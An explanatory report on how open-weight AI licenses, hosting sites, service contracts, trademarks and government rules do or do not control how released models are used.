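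The power to edit a policy could matter a great deal, because a policy can do more than ban particular uses. Llama 4's policy withholds the license's main grant of rights from people and companies based in the European Union, for any version of the model that handles more than text. Meta did this at release, so existing users lost nothing. But if Meta can edit the policy for people who already have the model, it could try to exclude another region the same way.

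A developer that relies on a new ban would have to show that users knew about it. Henderson and Lemley (2024) report in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that most US courts require a website to give visitors reasonable notice of its terms, which is a low bar. By the same logic, an email to everyone who had registered to download a model would probably be enough notice of a new ban. An unannounced edit to a web page would be much weaker notice, though TII could answer that its license told users to check. Neither method helps with people whose names the developer doesn't know.

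MiniMax avoided this problem with M2.5 by leaving out any clause for updating the license's bans. That gives MiniMax less flexibility, but Ana can save one file and know what she agreed to. With the Falcon license, she would also have to look up the current rules.

### Remote restriction and the duty to update

CompVis and Google reserved the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise" when someone breaks the license, but the clause doesn't give them any means of doing so. A file of weights has no connection to its developer, and as Henderson and Lemley point out, many interchangeable programs can run it. Google could cut off a customer who used Gemma through Google's own cloud, but a company can usually do that under its cloud contract. At most, the clause would protect a developer from complaints if the developer someday found a technical way to block misuse.

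OpenRAIL-M also requires users to make "reasonable efforts to use the latest version". Google's original Gemma terms included a similar requirement. Willison (2024) objected that a big advantage of running your own copy of a model is that nobody can update it and break prompts you have carefully tested.

According to the RAIL Initiative, which promotes these licenses, the clause arose because the BigScience Workshop, which made the BLOOM model, worried that critical failures might cause unforeseen harm. If one occurred, the developers would publish a corrected model and users would have to try to switch to it. But people read the clause as a duty to install every update, even one that made the model worse. Hugging Face's *CreativeML Open RAIL++-M License* (2022) dropped it three months after CompVis had used it, and Google had removed its own version by March 2025.

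In theory, a developer could use such a clause to tighten the terms of an old release by publishing a new one. Suppose Ben uses version 1 of a model under OpenRAIL-M. The developer publishes version 2 under a license that requires a fee, then tells Ben he must make reasonable efforts to use it. Ben could object with good reason that reasonable efforts hardly include paying a fee he never agreed to, and that the license defines the "Model" as the weights it accompanies, so a newly trained model may not be a version of it.

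A narrower duty to replace a model only when it has a serious, announced flaw would be easier to defend. It might help with a company that had missed the announcement, but someone who wanted the flawed model would ignore the duty.

### Ending the license

Google, Meta and MiniMax can each end the license of someone who breaks its terms, and that person must then delete the model. ConductAtlas' *Llama Community License Agreement* quotes Meta's version of this clause. OpenRAIL-M and the Falcon license have no such clause, but they grant rights "subject to" their terms, so a use they ban is still unlicensed.

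The difference affects how much a user can lose. Suppose a clinic uses Stable Diffusion to design posters and to help interpret medical scans. OpenRAIL-M forbids interpreting medical results, but the clinic could stop doing that and keep making posters. If a company broke the Gemma policy in one project, Google could end its permission to use Gemma in every project, along with any models the company had fine-tuned from Gemma. This is a serious threat to a company with several products built on the same model.

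MiniMax's license also ends automatically if the user sues anyone for intellectual property infringement over the model or its outputs. A newspaper that used M2.5 and then sued MiniMax for training on its articles would lose its license to the model.

Terminating a license is much less effective against private users, because the developer is unlikely to discover their breaches. Even if the developer did discover one, it would still need a court order and a way to check that every copy had been deleted.

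California lawmakers nevertheless expected developers to use this power. Under the state's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, developers must build hidden labels into the content their systems generate. Henderson and Lemley quote a provision requiring developers to revoke a license within 96 hours if they know the licensee has modified the system so that it can no longer add the labels. The licensee must then stop using the system. Complying would be difficult for a developer that had released its model under Apache 2.0 and promised never to revoke the grant.

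### Whether copyright covers weights

All these powers are weaker if copyright doesn't cover model weights. Henderson and Lemley think US copyright probably doesn't protect them in most cases.

Copyright requires a human author, and a model's weights may not have one. In 2023 the US Copyright Office compared prompting an AI system to giving instructions to a commissioned artist, because the system determines how they are carried out. Henderson and Lemley view training similarly, since developers choose the data and methods but an automated process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights.

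Copyright also doesn't protect a procedure or method of operation, however original. Weights are in effect a long formula for turning inputs into outputs, so they look more like a method than a piece of writing.

A developer could reply that courts protect object code, the ones and zeros a computer runs, even though people can't read it. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of source code that programmers wrote, whereas nobody wrote an original version of the weights. I find this convincing for a typical large model, but less so for a small model whose developer wrote or individually selected most of the training examples.

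The developer could also claim that the weights embody its creative selection of training data. But the United States has no separate right in databases, and gathering whatever is available online isn't very creative. Arguing that the weights contain the dataset would also help the writers and artists who are suing developers for copying, because developers usually respond that their models rarely store the works they learned from.

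Jewitt and colleagues contrast two US rulings from 2025. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, the court rejected a fair use defense for training on copyrighted material, while in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Meta largely succeeded with one. Both cases were about a developer's right to use other people's work and did not address whether the developer owns the resulting weights.

Even if copyright covers weights, it may not help a developer enforce every ban. US law separates conditions, which limit the permission a license grants, from covenants, which are promises that only contract law enforces. Henderson and Lemley cite *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), in which a federal appeals court held that breaking a software license infringes copyright only if the broken term is connected to one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying. A requirement to include the license with every copy clearly has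 that connection. A ban on giving medical advice concerns how someone uses the model's answers, so a court might treat it as a covenant.

### What a contract can and cannot reach

Without copyright, the developer would have to rely mainly on contract, which generally binds only people who agreed to it. Suppose Ana downloads a model from the developer's official page and clicks to accept the terms. Ben downloads the same model from a mirror that doesn't mention any terms. Both then use it for something the developer bans.

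| | If copyright covers the weights | If copyright doesn't cover the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, who accepted the terms | The developer can sue for breach of contract and perhaps for infringement | The developer can sue only for breach of contract, and the claim may fail |
| Ben, who never saw the terms | Ben needs a license to copy the model, so the developer can enforce its conditions | The developer probably has no claim against Ben |

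Google tried to cover people like Ben, who got the model from a mirror. Its terms define Gemma to include the model "regardless of the source that you obtained it from", and state that anyone who uses it agrees to them. But Google can't create an agreement with Ben by writing one he has never seen. Google would have a better case if the mirror included the notice file that it requires with every copy, since Ben could then have found the terms.

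The OpenRAIL, Gemma and Falcon licenses also require Ana to impose the use restrictions on anyone she gives the model to. If she had put up the mirror without them, the developer could sue her. But Ben still wouldn't be a party to the contract, and neither would the people who downloaded from him. Henderson and Lemley found that people regularly repost models with the terms changed or missing, and that at least one website offered Stable Diffusion without showing any terms.

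The claim against Ana has its own problem, preemption. Federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that amount to copyright claims, so a developer can't necessarily use a contract to get rights that Congress chose not to give it. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court largely exempted contracts from this rule because they bind only the people who agree to them. Many courts still follow that decision, but Henderson and Lemley report that some have turned against it in recent years, including federal appeals courts in New York and Ohio and perhaps the one that covers California. The California court matters most because Google's terms send disputes to Santa Clara County.

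Copyright law is more likely to preempt a ban on copying or hosting a model, which closely resembles copyright, than a ban on using the model to harass people. Bans on competition are even harder to enforce because they also raise antitrust problems. Llama 2's license, for example, prohibited using the model or its output to improve other language models. Meta dropped that ban in Llama 3.1, possibly for reasons unrelated to the law. Terms that protect a developer's business are therefore probably somewhat harder to enforce than terms that protect the public.

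This is all US law. A dispute over MiniMax's license would go to arbitrators in Singapore, who might decide differently, and their decisions usually wouldn't set a precedent.

### The case for responsible AI licenses

The RAIL Initiative argues that developers should be able to share a model widely and still state what they don't want people to do with it. The restrictions carry over to derivative models, much as copyleft terms do. When someone breaks them, the developer can start by talking to that person, who may have made an honest mistake, and then ask the site hosting the offending model to remove it. The Initiative sees going to court as a last resort, and its case for use restrictions doesn't depend on winning lawsuits.

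The RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* adds that restrictions deter misuse even if nobody enforces them, because "there is always an enforcement potential". But it says restrictions alone might not be enough for some misuses.

A developer might reasonably want terms like those in SIL International's version of the license. SIL publishes models for indigenous languages and wrote its own restrictions to protect the communities that speak them. A university or charity that wants to work with those communities has good reasons to comply, regardless of how a court would rule on the weights.

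Open Future's *Falcon 180B, open source AI and control over compute* also defends limits on behavior as a way to balance sharing against risk. It is more critical of Falcon's hosting clause, which requires companies to get TII's permission before selling access to the model.

Henderson and Lemley doubt that these terms do much in practice. As of December 2024, they knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its rules on responsible use, despite some obvious opportunities. People had used Stable Diffusion and similar models to make sexual images of real people without their consent, which the licenses almost universally prohibited. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney used California's law against unfair business practices to sue the operators of websites that produced such images.

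In March 2023, Meta sent copyright takedown notices to sites hosting unofficial copies of Llama. It eventually gave up as copies multiplied and people began to contest the notices. The RAIL Initiative's plan to rely on hosts could run into similar trouble, since a host has less reason to remove a file if the developer may not own any rights in it.

Broad terms can also discourage legitimate research. Midjourney, which runs a closed image generator, once warned users that it would "come find" anyone whose copyright infringement cost it money. At the time, researchers were testing whether image generators reproduced copyrighted work. Midjourney removed the warning after researchers complained that it had a chilling effect.

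Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures ban harmful uses directly. A statute applies to everyone in its jurisdiction, whether or not they accepted the license, and the victim or a prosecutor can enforce it without waiting for the developer. For serious misuse, a statute seems clearly better. Licenses may still be useful where no law exists yet, mostly by influencing organizations that try to follow the rules.

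The RAIL Initiative also warns that if developers switch a permissively released model to an OpenRAIL, some users may leave, stay on the old version or fork it.

### How well terms survive copying

Jewitt and colleagues measured how often license terms stay with models as people reuse them. They started with the 1.9 million models on Hugging Face in August 2025 and kept those with at least one "like", plus the models those were built from. They then looked for the datasets used to train each model and the GitHub applications that loaded it. They found 124,278 chains from a dataset to a model to an application, covering 3,338 datasets, 6,664 models and 28,516 applications.

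The audit found that most permissively labeled models lacked the license text. Even when a model had both the text and a copyright notice, applications kept the notice in only 121 of 2,104 cases (5.75%). Models trained on properly documented datasets kept the dataset's notice more often, in 16 of 58 cases.

Large organizations were no more careful. Jewitt and colleagues examined 462 models and datasets from the 15 most-followed verified organizations in their sample. Only seven of the 462 had both the license text and a copyright notice, and 12 of the 15 organizations never included the license text.

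The 5.75% figure probably makes users look more careless than they are. The researchers identified applications by finding code that loads a model by its Hugging Face name. Many of these applications presumably download the model when they run and don't distribute a copy, so they may have had no duty to reproduce the notice. The researchers also searched for the notice's exact wording, ignoring only punctuation and capitalization, so they would have missed credits that were worded differently.

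The audit also covered only MIT, Apache 2.0 and BSD labels, so it doesn't directly measure how well use restrictions survive. Restrictive licenses might survive better, because Google and Meta require a notice file with each copy and Meta makes people accept the terms before an official download. But Laufer and colleagues found that labels tend to become more permissive as people make new models from old ones, which suggests that restrictions get lost too.

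License text can also change slightly as people copy it. The Hugging Face user papahawk reposted the Falcon license with the rules intact, but the sample copyright notice at the end names "Papa Hawk" as the owner. Someone who found only that copy might write to the wrong person for permission.

### What OpenMDW gives up

OpenMDW, the permissive license written to cover everything in a model release, takes the opposite approach. It doesn't ban particular uses.

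A developer that chooses OpenMDW therefore gives up the main powers that the other licenses try to reserve. It can't add a ban later, tell users to move to a new version or end a license because it disapproves of how someone uses the model. This makes little difference with a scammer who has a private copy, but the developer gives up real influence over a large company that would have obeyed the restrictions.

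In return, a permissive license depends much less on whether copyright covers model weights. If a court held that it doesn't, a developer using OpenRAIL-M would lose its best argument against people like Ben, while one using OpenMDW would lose very little because it had already given Ben permission.

### What would settle the question

A US appeals court ruling on whether copyright covers model weights would settle the most questions. The best test case would involve someone in Ben's position, who took a model from a mirror, never accepted any terms and used it for a banned purpose. A contract claim would be so weak that the court would probably have to decide whether the developer held a copyright in the weights. If the court found that it did, developers could sue people who had never dealt with them, although the court would also have to decide whether the ban was a condition of the license.

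A successful lawsuit against someone like Ana would show that at least one use restriction can be enforced as a contract, but it would not resolve the question of mirror copies. A settlement would show even less, because a company might pay to avoid the cost of a trial.

None of these cases would test the power to change a use policy later. To test it, a developer like TII or Google would have to add a ban, notify its users and then enforce the ban against someone who had downloaded the model before the change. The developer would have the best chance against a company that had registered for the download, received the notice and continued the banned use.

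## What hosts, service providers and governments can still control

A developer that wants to enforce a license has to find the person who broke it and may have to sue. Other organizations can act more directly. A website can delete a file, a cloud company can refuse to serve a customer, and a government can ban a harmful use whether or not the user accepted a license.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that control mostly shifts to hosts and service providers after a model's release. Concordia AI, a safety organization, developed the framework with Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5.3. It explains that once people have downloaded the weights, the developer has no central point from which to observe their use. Checking users' identities and monitoring use therefore fall to the sites that distribute models and the businesses that run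 them, which the framework calls "the main remaining levers".

Z.ai benefits from this conclusion because it assigns some of the work to others. But developers would also have more to do before release, and the framework's point about downloaded copies is correct. It is less clear how much hosts, service providers and governments can achieve.

| Lever | Who holds it | What it reaches | What it misses |
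|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a file | Hosting sites | New downloads from that site | Existing copies and other sites |
| Access gate | The uploader or the hosting site | People who download from that page | People who get the file from someone else |
| Contract | The developer and a hosted model service | Everyone who uses the model through that service | Other hosts and private copies |
| Trademark | The developer | Misleading use of the model's name | The same weights under another name |
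| Ban on a use | Governments | People and companies they can identify | Most private use that nobody reports |
| Purchasing rule | Governments | Public agencies and contractors | Other buyers |
| Order to withdraw | Governments | The developer's own page and service | Copies in other hands |

### What Hugging Face forbids

Hugging Face's content policy applies to everything people upload, whatever the license. It bans content that attempts to generate malicious code and content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" (quoted in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*).

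According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, before uploading a model, people must take steps to reduce the risk that it could produce child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. Hugging Face can remove content that breaks the rules and close the uploader's account. In older guidance, Hugging Face also said that if users flagged a model as high risk, it would consider showing the model less prominently, asking the owner to make it private or restricting who could download it.

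The word "designed" makes the ban on hacking tools difficult to apply, because a model that finds security flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, notes that Hugging Face works with a company that scans models for malicious code. Those scans protect the person downloading the file, but they can't show whether that person will use the model to attack someone else.

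Hosts therefore have to look at the context. GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* lists some of the factors GitHub considers, including a project's marketing, its documentation and the kind of support its maintainers provide.

### The model Hugging Face removed in October 2026

In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a modified version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had explicitly marketed for cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July the site hosted more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated that someone had removed their safeguards. Many of these models were still there in November, including others from the same uploader.

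Hugging Face may allow unrestricted models but remove those marketed for cyberattacks. This would fit the wording of its policy, and there is a reasonable case for it, since researchers or fiction writers might want a model that never refuses. But Stokel-Walker found other models on the site that were also marketed for cyberattacks, and Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it had removed only one. It may have just been responding to a complaint.

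A rule that depends on how a model is marketed is also easy to get around, because an uploader can rewrite the description without changing the weights.

Removing these models could still do some good. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip out safeguards themselves, but that this is different from offering the result to everyone. Tse and colleagues make a similar point. They divide potential users into four groups, from ordinary people who rely on ready-made tools to organizations with resources comparable to the developer's. Once a skilled team publishes a model without safeguards, ordinary users can download it without having the team's skills. If a host removes the file, they can no longer get it there, though the skilled team is unaffected.

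The figure of 6,500 is a poor measure of the total danger, because many of these models may be too weak to help a serious attacker and several may be versions of the same original. A host with limited staff would do better to start with derivatives of the most capable models. GLM-5.3 would be near the top of the list. Stokel-Walker cites a test by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts.

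### When people move a model to another site

A host can remove a model only from its own site. In 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, decided to stop hosting models of real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users organized on the chat service Discord to save the models and upload them to Hugging Face. Some shared software that transferred them in batches.

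Civitai had told the original uploaders that it would delete their models after a short delay. The delay was considerate to people who had done nothing harmful, but it also gave others time to copy the models. For a model that is causing serious harm, a host should probably disable access first and hear the uploader's objections afterward.

Payment companies also have some influence. Civitai changed its rules because of pressure from the firms that processed its payments. A site that charges customers can't easily ignore such pressure, but volunteers who share files for free can.

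Developers can ask a host to remove a copy by claiming that it infringes their intellectual property. At Hugging Face, the uploader can reply with a counter-notification. If the reply meets the legal requirements, Hugging Face informs the developer, who then has 14 US business days to take legal action. If Z.ai complained about a derivative and the uploader contested the complaint, Z.ai would have to drop the matter or go to court, and the court might rule that copyright doesn't cover the weights at all. The procedure therefore works best against people who don't object, as Meta found with the first Llama model.

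### What an access gate does

A model's author can make it "gated" on Hugging Face, which means people have to request access to it. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* on gating groups of models, approval is automatic by default, so anyone who agrees to share their contact information gets the files. The owner can choose to review each request instead.

An automatic gate keeps almost nobody out, but it gives the developer a list of people to contact. That list could be useful if the developer later finds a dangerous flaw, or if the license lets it ban another use and it needs to show that users knew about the ban. The gate also helps the developer prove that Ana accepted the terms before she downloaded the model.

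Manual review can exclude people, though the reviewer may know little about an applicant beyond what the applicant has written. It also has to be in place from the start. If a model has been freely available for a year, Ben can get it from a mirror without going through review. Tse and colleagues recommend gated access mainly as an alternative to full release, for models whose risks are tolerable only with extra precautions.

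### NVIDIA's planned purchase of Hugging Face

Hugging Face's policies matter a great deal because it hosts so many models. It has more than 18 million users, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, announced on September 3, 2026 that NVIDIA had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion.

NVIDIA doesn't own Hugging Face yet, although Stokel-Walker refers to the purchase as if it had already happened. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on December 4 that NVIDIA still expected to complete the deal in the first half of 2027. Shareholders would receive about $11.9 billion, and up to $1 billion would go toward retaining employees. The deal also needs regulators' approval, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face*.

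That approval isn't certain. *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) says the US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would let NVIDIA "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and whether NVIDIA could use the site to hurt its rivals.

Huang promises that Hugging Face will support models from every developer and won't require anyone to use NVIDIA's chips. These promises address the worry about competition but leave open which harmful models the site will remove. Huang mentions safety only as one of several things NVIDIA could help improve.

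NVIDIA sells more chips when more people run open models, so it has a reason to keep as many models available as possible. But it also depends on governments for permission to export its chips, so it might remove a model quickly if officials complained. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) describes the Hugging Face purchase as part of NVIDIA's effort to increase its control over the software and tools behind AI. If the deal closes, Hugging Face could reassure its users by publishing its reasons when it removes a model, especially one that competes with NVIDIA's own.

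### Contracts with hosted model services

A service that hosts an open-weight model has nearly the same control over its copy as OpenAI has over a closed model. The developer can regain some of that control by signing a contract with the host.

Large hosts are a natural place to start because there are few of them, they advertise which models they offer, and they have contracts and reputations to protect. Moonshot's agreement with DigitalOcean and MiniMax's with Ollama show that some hosts are willing to sign agreements with developers. Such an agreement could require a host to enforce a list of banned uses, avoid heavy compression or replace a flawed version. The full terms of these agreements don't seem to be public, so outsiders can't tell how many include such requirements.

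A contract with a host can also affect the host's customers. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI. In the Hugging Face thread about M2.7's license, one user said Cursor had to follow Fireworks' terms rather than Moonshot's license, because Fireworks had its own agreement with Moonshot. This is weak evidence, since the user was giving an opinion rather than describing a contract they had seen. But the arrangement makes sense, because Moonshot can enforce its contract with Fireworks, and Fireworks can enforce its own with Cursor, without asking a court whether copyright covers the weights.

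A host that already has GLM-5.2 under the MIT License has little reason to accept new restrictions on it unless the developer offers something in return. The host might agree in exchange for early access to the next model or help with running it. So contracts are likely to work much better for new models than for old ones.

These agreements also leave out any host that doesn't need to sign one, such as the smaller services that GLM-5.3's license exempts from a security review. A developer worried about misuse would need to include these hosts, since a customer who loses an account at Amazon can open one elsewhere.

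### Using a trademark against poor copies

A developer can let people copy a model and still object to how they use its name. The MIT License doesn't mention trademarks. Apache 2.0 withholds permission to use the developer's trademarks, except as needed to describe where the work came from. Trademark law protects names, so a trademark claim doesn't depend on whether copyright protects the weights.

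Users in the M2.7 thread suggested restricting use of the name to deal with hosts that sold poor versions of MiniMax's models. One proposed that the company stop requiring people to credit it, and instead forbid services to use the name unless they met certain standards, which might include a limit on compression, a minimum speed and support for the full length of text the model can handle.

This seems a better solution to that problem than a ban on unauthorized commercial use, because it wouldn't affect companies that use M2.7 privately. A careless host would have to improve its service, or rename the model and lose customers who were looking for M2.7.

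Elasticsearch is an encouraging precedent from software. Amazon could afford to copy and maintain it but had to give its version a new name, and Elastic thought this ended most of the confusion about whose product was whose.

Trademark law allows honest descriptions. A host can probably say that it offers "a compressed version of MiniMax M2.7" if that is true. MiniMax would have a stronger complaint if the host called a model simply "MiniMax M2.7" when it performed much worse than the original or was a different model. MiniMax would have to test the service to prove this, and hosts can change what they run from one day to the next.

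A trademark does much less to prevent misuse. Z.ai could object to its product's name on a derivative marketed for cyberattacks, and this might give Hugging Face a simple reason to remove the page. But the uploader could post the same file under a new name. The file would be just as dangerous, though it would be harder to find, which might put off some casual users.

### Laws against harmful uses

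A law can cover people who never saw a license. The European Union has banned AI "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude images of real people. The European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) that the ban took effect on December 2, 2026. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

The ban should be easiest to enforce against businesses. An app that wants paying customers has to advertise, accept payments and usually appear in an app store, so the authorities can find it or ask its advertising platform, payment processor or app store to stop serving it. The ban is only days old, so there is no evidence yet of how well this works.

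A person who makes such images at home is harder to hold accountable. The AI Act's duties for people who use AI systems don't apply to individuals who use them for personal, non-professional reasons, so victims will often have to rely on national criminal law and on the police identifying who made the image.

Tse and colleagues also point out that a hosted service can add a hidden label to everything it generates, but someone with the weights can run the model without adding one, or retrain it to remove a label that the developer built in. Investigators may then be unable to show that an image came from AI, let alone from a particular model.

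### Restricting who may buy or use a model

Governments can also decide which AI models they and their suppliers use. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the report named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor as examples. The chairs consider this use a security risk and want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also want the US to develop more open models of its own.

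This is only a recommendation, but a rule of this kind could work on large contractors, because they would risk losing government business if they lied. It wouldn't affect a company that sells nothing to the government and has no role in infrastructure.

Even a contractor that wanted to comply might not know that a model it bought from a smaller firm was derived from Alibaba's Qwen, because so many models have no documented parentage. Tse and colleagues describe methods for identifying a derivative's base model, but people can defeat them with some effort. The government would have to decide how much checking a contractor must do and whether a distant descendant of a Chinese model counts as Chinese.

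The House chairs also warned that removing the models later would take years. That estimate seems too pessimistic for a company that can send the same requests to another model through a shared interface, but it may be realistic for one that has retrained a model and built several products on it.

### What the EU can order a developer to do

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. If the provider doesn't comply, Article 101 allows the Commission to fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

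It isn't obvious what recalling weights would mean, because the Act defines "withdrawal" and "recall" for AI systems rather than models. Withdrawing a system means preventing it from reaching the market, while recalling it means getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling it.

If the Commission asked a developer to recall an open-weight model, the developer could delete its own page for the model, shut down its service and tell the hosts it has contracts with to stop offering the model. It could also warn everyone who had registered to download the weights. It couldn't disable copies people had already downloaded, though the Commission might accept that it had done everything in its power.

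Such an order could still have more effect than a voluntary withdrawal. Microsoft's removal of VibeVoice left other people free to host the larger model. A public finding by the Commission that a model was too dangerous would probably persuade large hosts and most European companies to stop hosting or using it, even if the order wasn't addressed to them.

People who make derivatives may also have duties. Tse and colleagues explain that, under EU rules, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider if the changes significantly affect its capabilities, generality or systemic risk. This helps when a known company made the changes, but much less when the Commission has only a username to identify who made them.

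### The July 2026 dispute over open weights

American officials considered stronger measures against Chinese developers in 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the White House could sanction them. Two days after reporting on that threat, SiliconANGLE reported that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's leading model.

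The Commerce Department had also considered putting several Chinese AI companies on its Entity List the year before. According to SiliconANGLE, this would have effectively barred American companies from using those companies' models without a license. It would probably have affected hosts and large businesses most, given the doubts about whether the government can ban weights that anyone can download.

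The open letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", co-written by Huang, came out on July 24 in defense of open-weight models. Constantin reports that SpaceX, OpenAI and Google joined over the weekend, and NVIDIA later said more than 200 companies and organizations had signed.

Anthropic had not signed by July 27. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that the whole tech industry except Anthropic had come out in favor of open-source AI, which made Anthropic sound like a supporter of a ban. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

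Amodei wanted the government to do three other things:

- Restrict exports of the powerful chips that companies use to train and run AI.
- Stop developers from training models on large amounts of output from their competitors' models.
- Require safety tests for sufficiently powerful models, whether open or closed.

None of the companies in this dispute was asking for a blanket ban. They disagreed more about what should happen when an open model is powerful enough to be dangerous. Both sides also had money at stake, since NVIDIA sells chips to people who run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with open ones.

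Two of Amodei's proposals would mostly affect a model before its release, but chip controls can also limit who can run a large model after its weights are released. They would do little to stop misuse in countries where people can buy or rent the chips freely, including the United States.

### Private use on one's own computer

Tse and colleagues' claim about the remaining means of control is hardest to defend when someone downloads a model and runs it at home. No hosted service receives the requests, and a hosting site has at most a record of the download. How many people can do this depends largely on the model's size, because a computer normally needs enough memory to hold all the weights.

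The table gives rough figures. For the first three models, they are based on compressing the weights to half a byte per parameter. The figure for Kimi K3 is the size of the files Moonshot released.

| Model | Parameters | Memory for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| VibeVoice, larger version | 7 billion | 3.5 GB |
| MiniMax M2 | 230 billion | 115 GB |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 377 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,560 GB |

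The speech model would fit on an ordinary gaming computer. One user in the M2.7 thread wrote that many fans of MiniMax's models had 200 to 400 GB of graphics memory. That much memory is expensive, but it is enough to run M2 comfortably and perhaps GLM-5.3, which would need some extra memory. Almost no individuals have the hardware to run Kimi K3.

The framework's claim is quite convincing for K3. Tse and colleagues themselves expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and retraining them takes a lot of computing power and expertise. Most other people would have to use K3 through a host. For voice cloning, by contrast, monitoring of hosts would miss anyone who preferred to run a model privately.

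Someone without a powerful computer can also rent one. The cloud company then knows who is paying and how many chips they use, but it may not know which model they are running. It could check the identity of customers who rent enough chips to run something like K3. This would make it harder for a criminal group to stay anonymous, but it would also somewhat reduce everyone else's privacy. Inspecting what customers run would be far more intrusive, and businesses with confidential data would object.

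Tse and colleagues suggest that developers could learn about private misuse indirectly by studying how people abuse similar hosted models, watching for dangerous derivatives on public sites and sharing warnings about incidents. These methods can help developers anticipate kinds of misuse, but not identify a particular person with a private copy. Tse and colleagues accept that the methods still leave a gap in monitoring.

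When someone runs a model privately, the authorities will usually have to start from the harm, such as a fraudulent phone call or a break-in, and work back to the person responsible. They will probably have to do this more often, because small models like GLM-5.3-Flash are catching up with older, larger ones. If home computers can eventually run models with abilities that now require a data center, hosts and cloud companies will see a smaller share of AI use.
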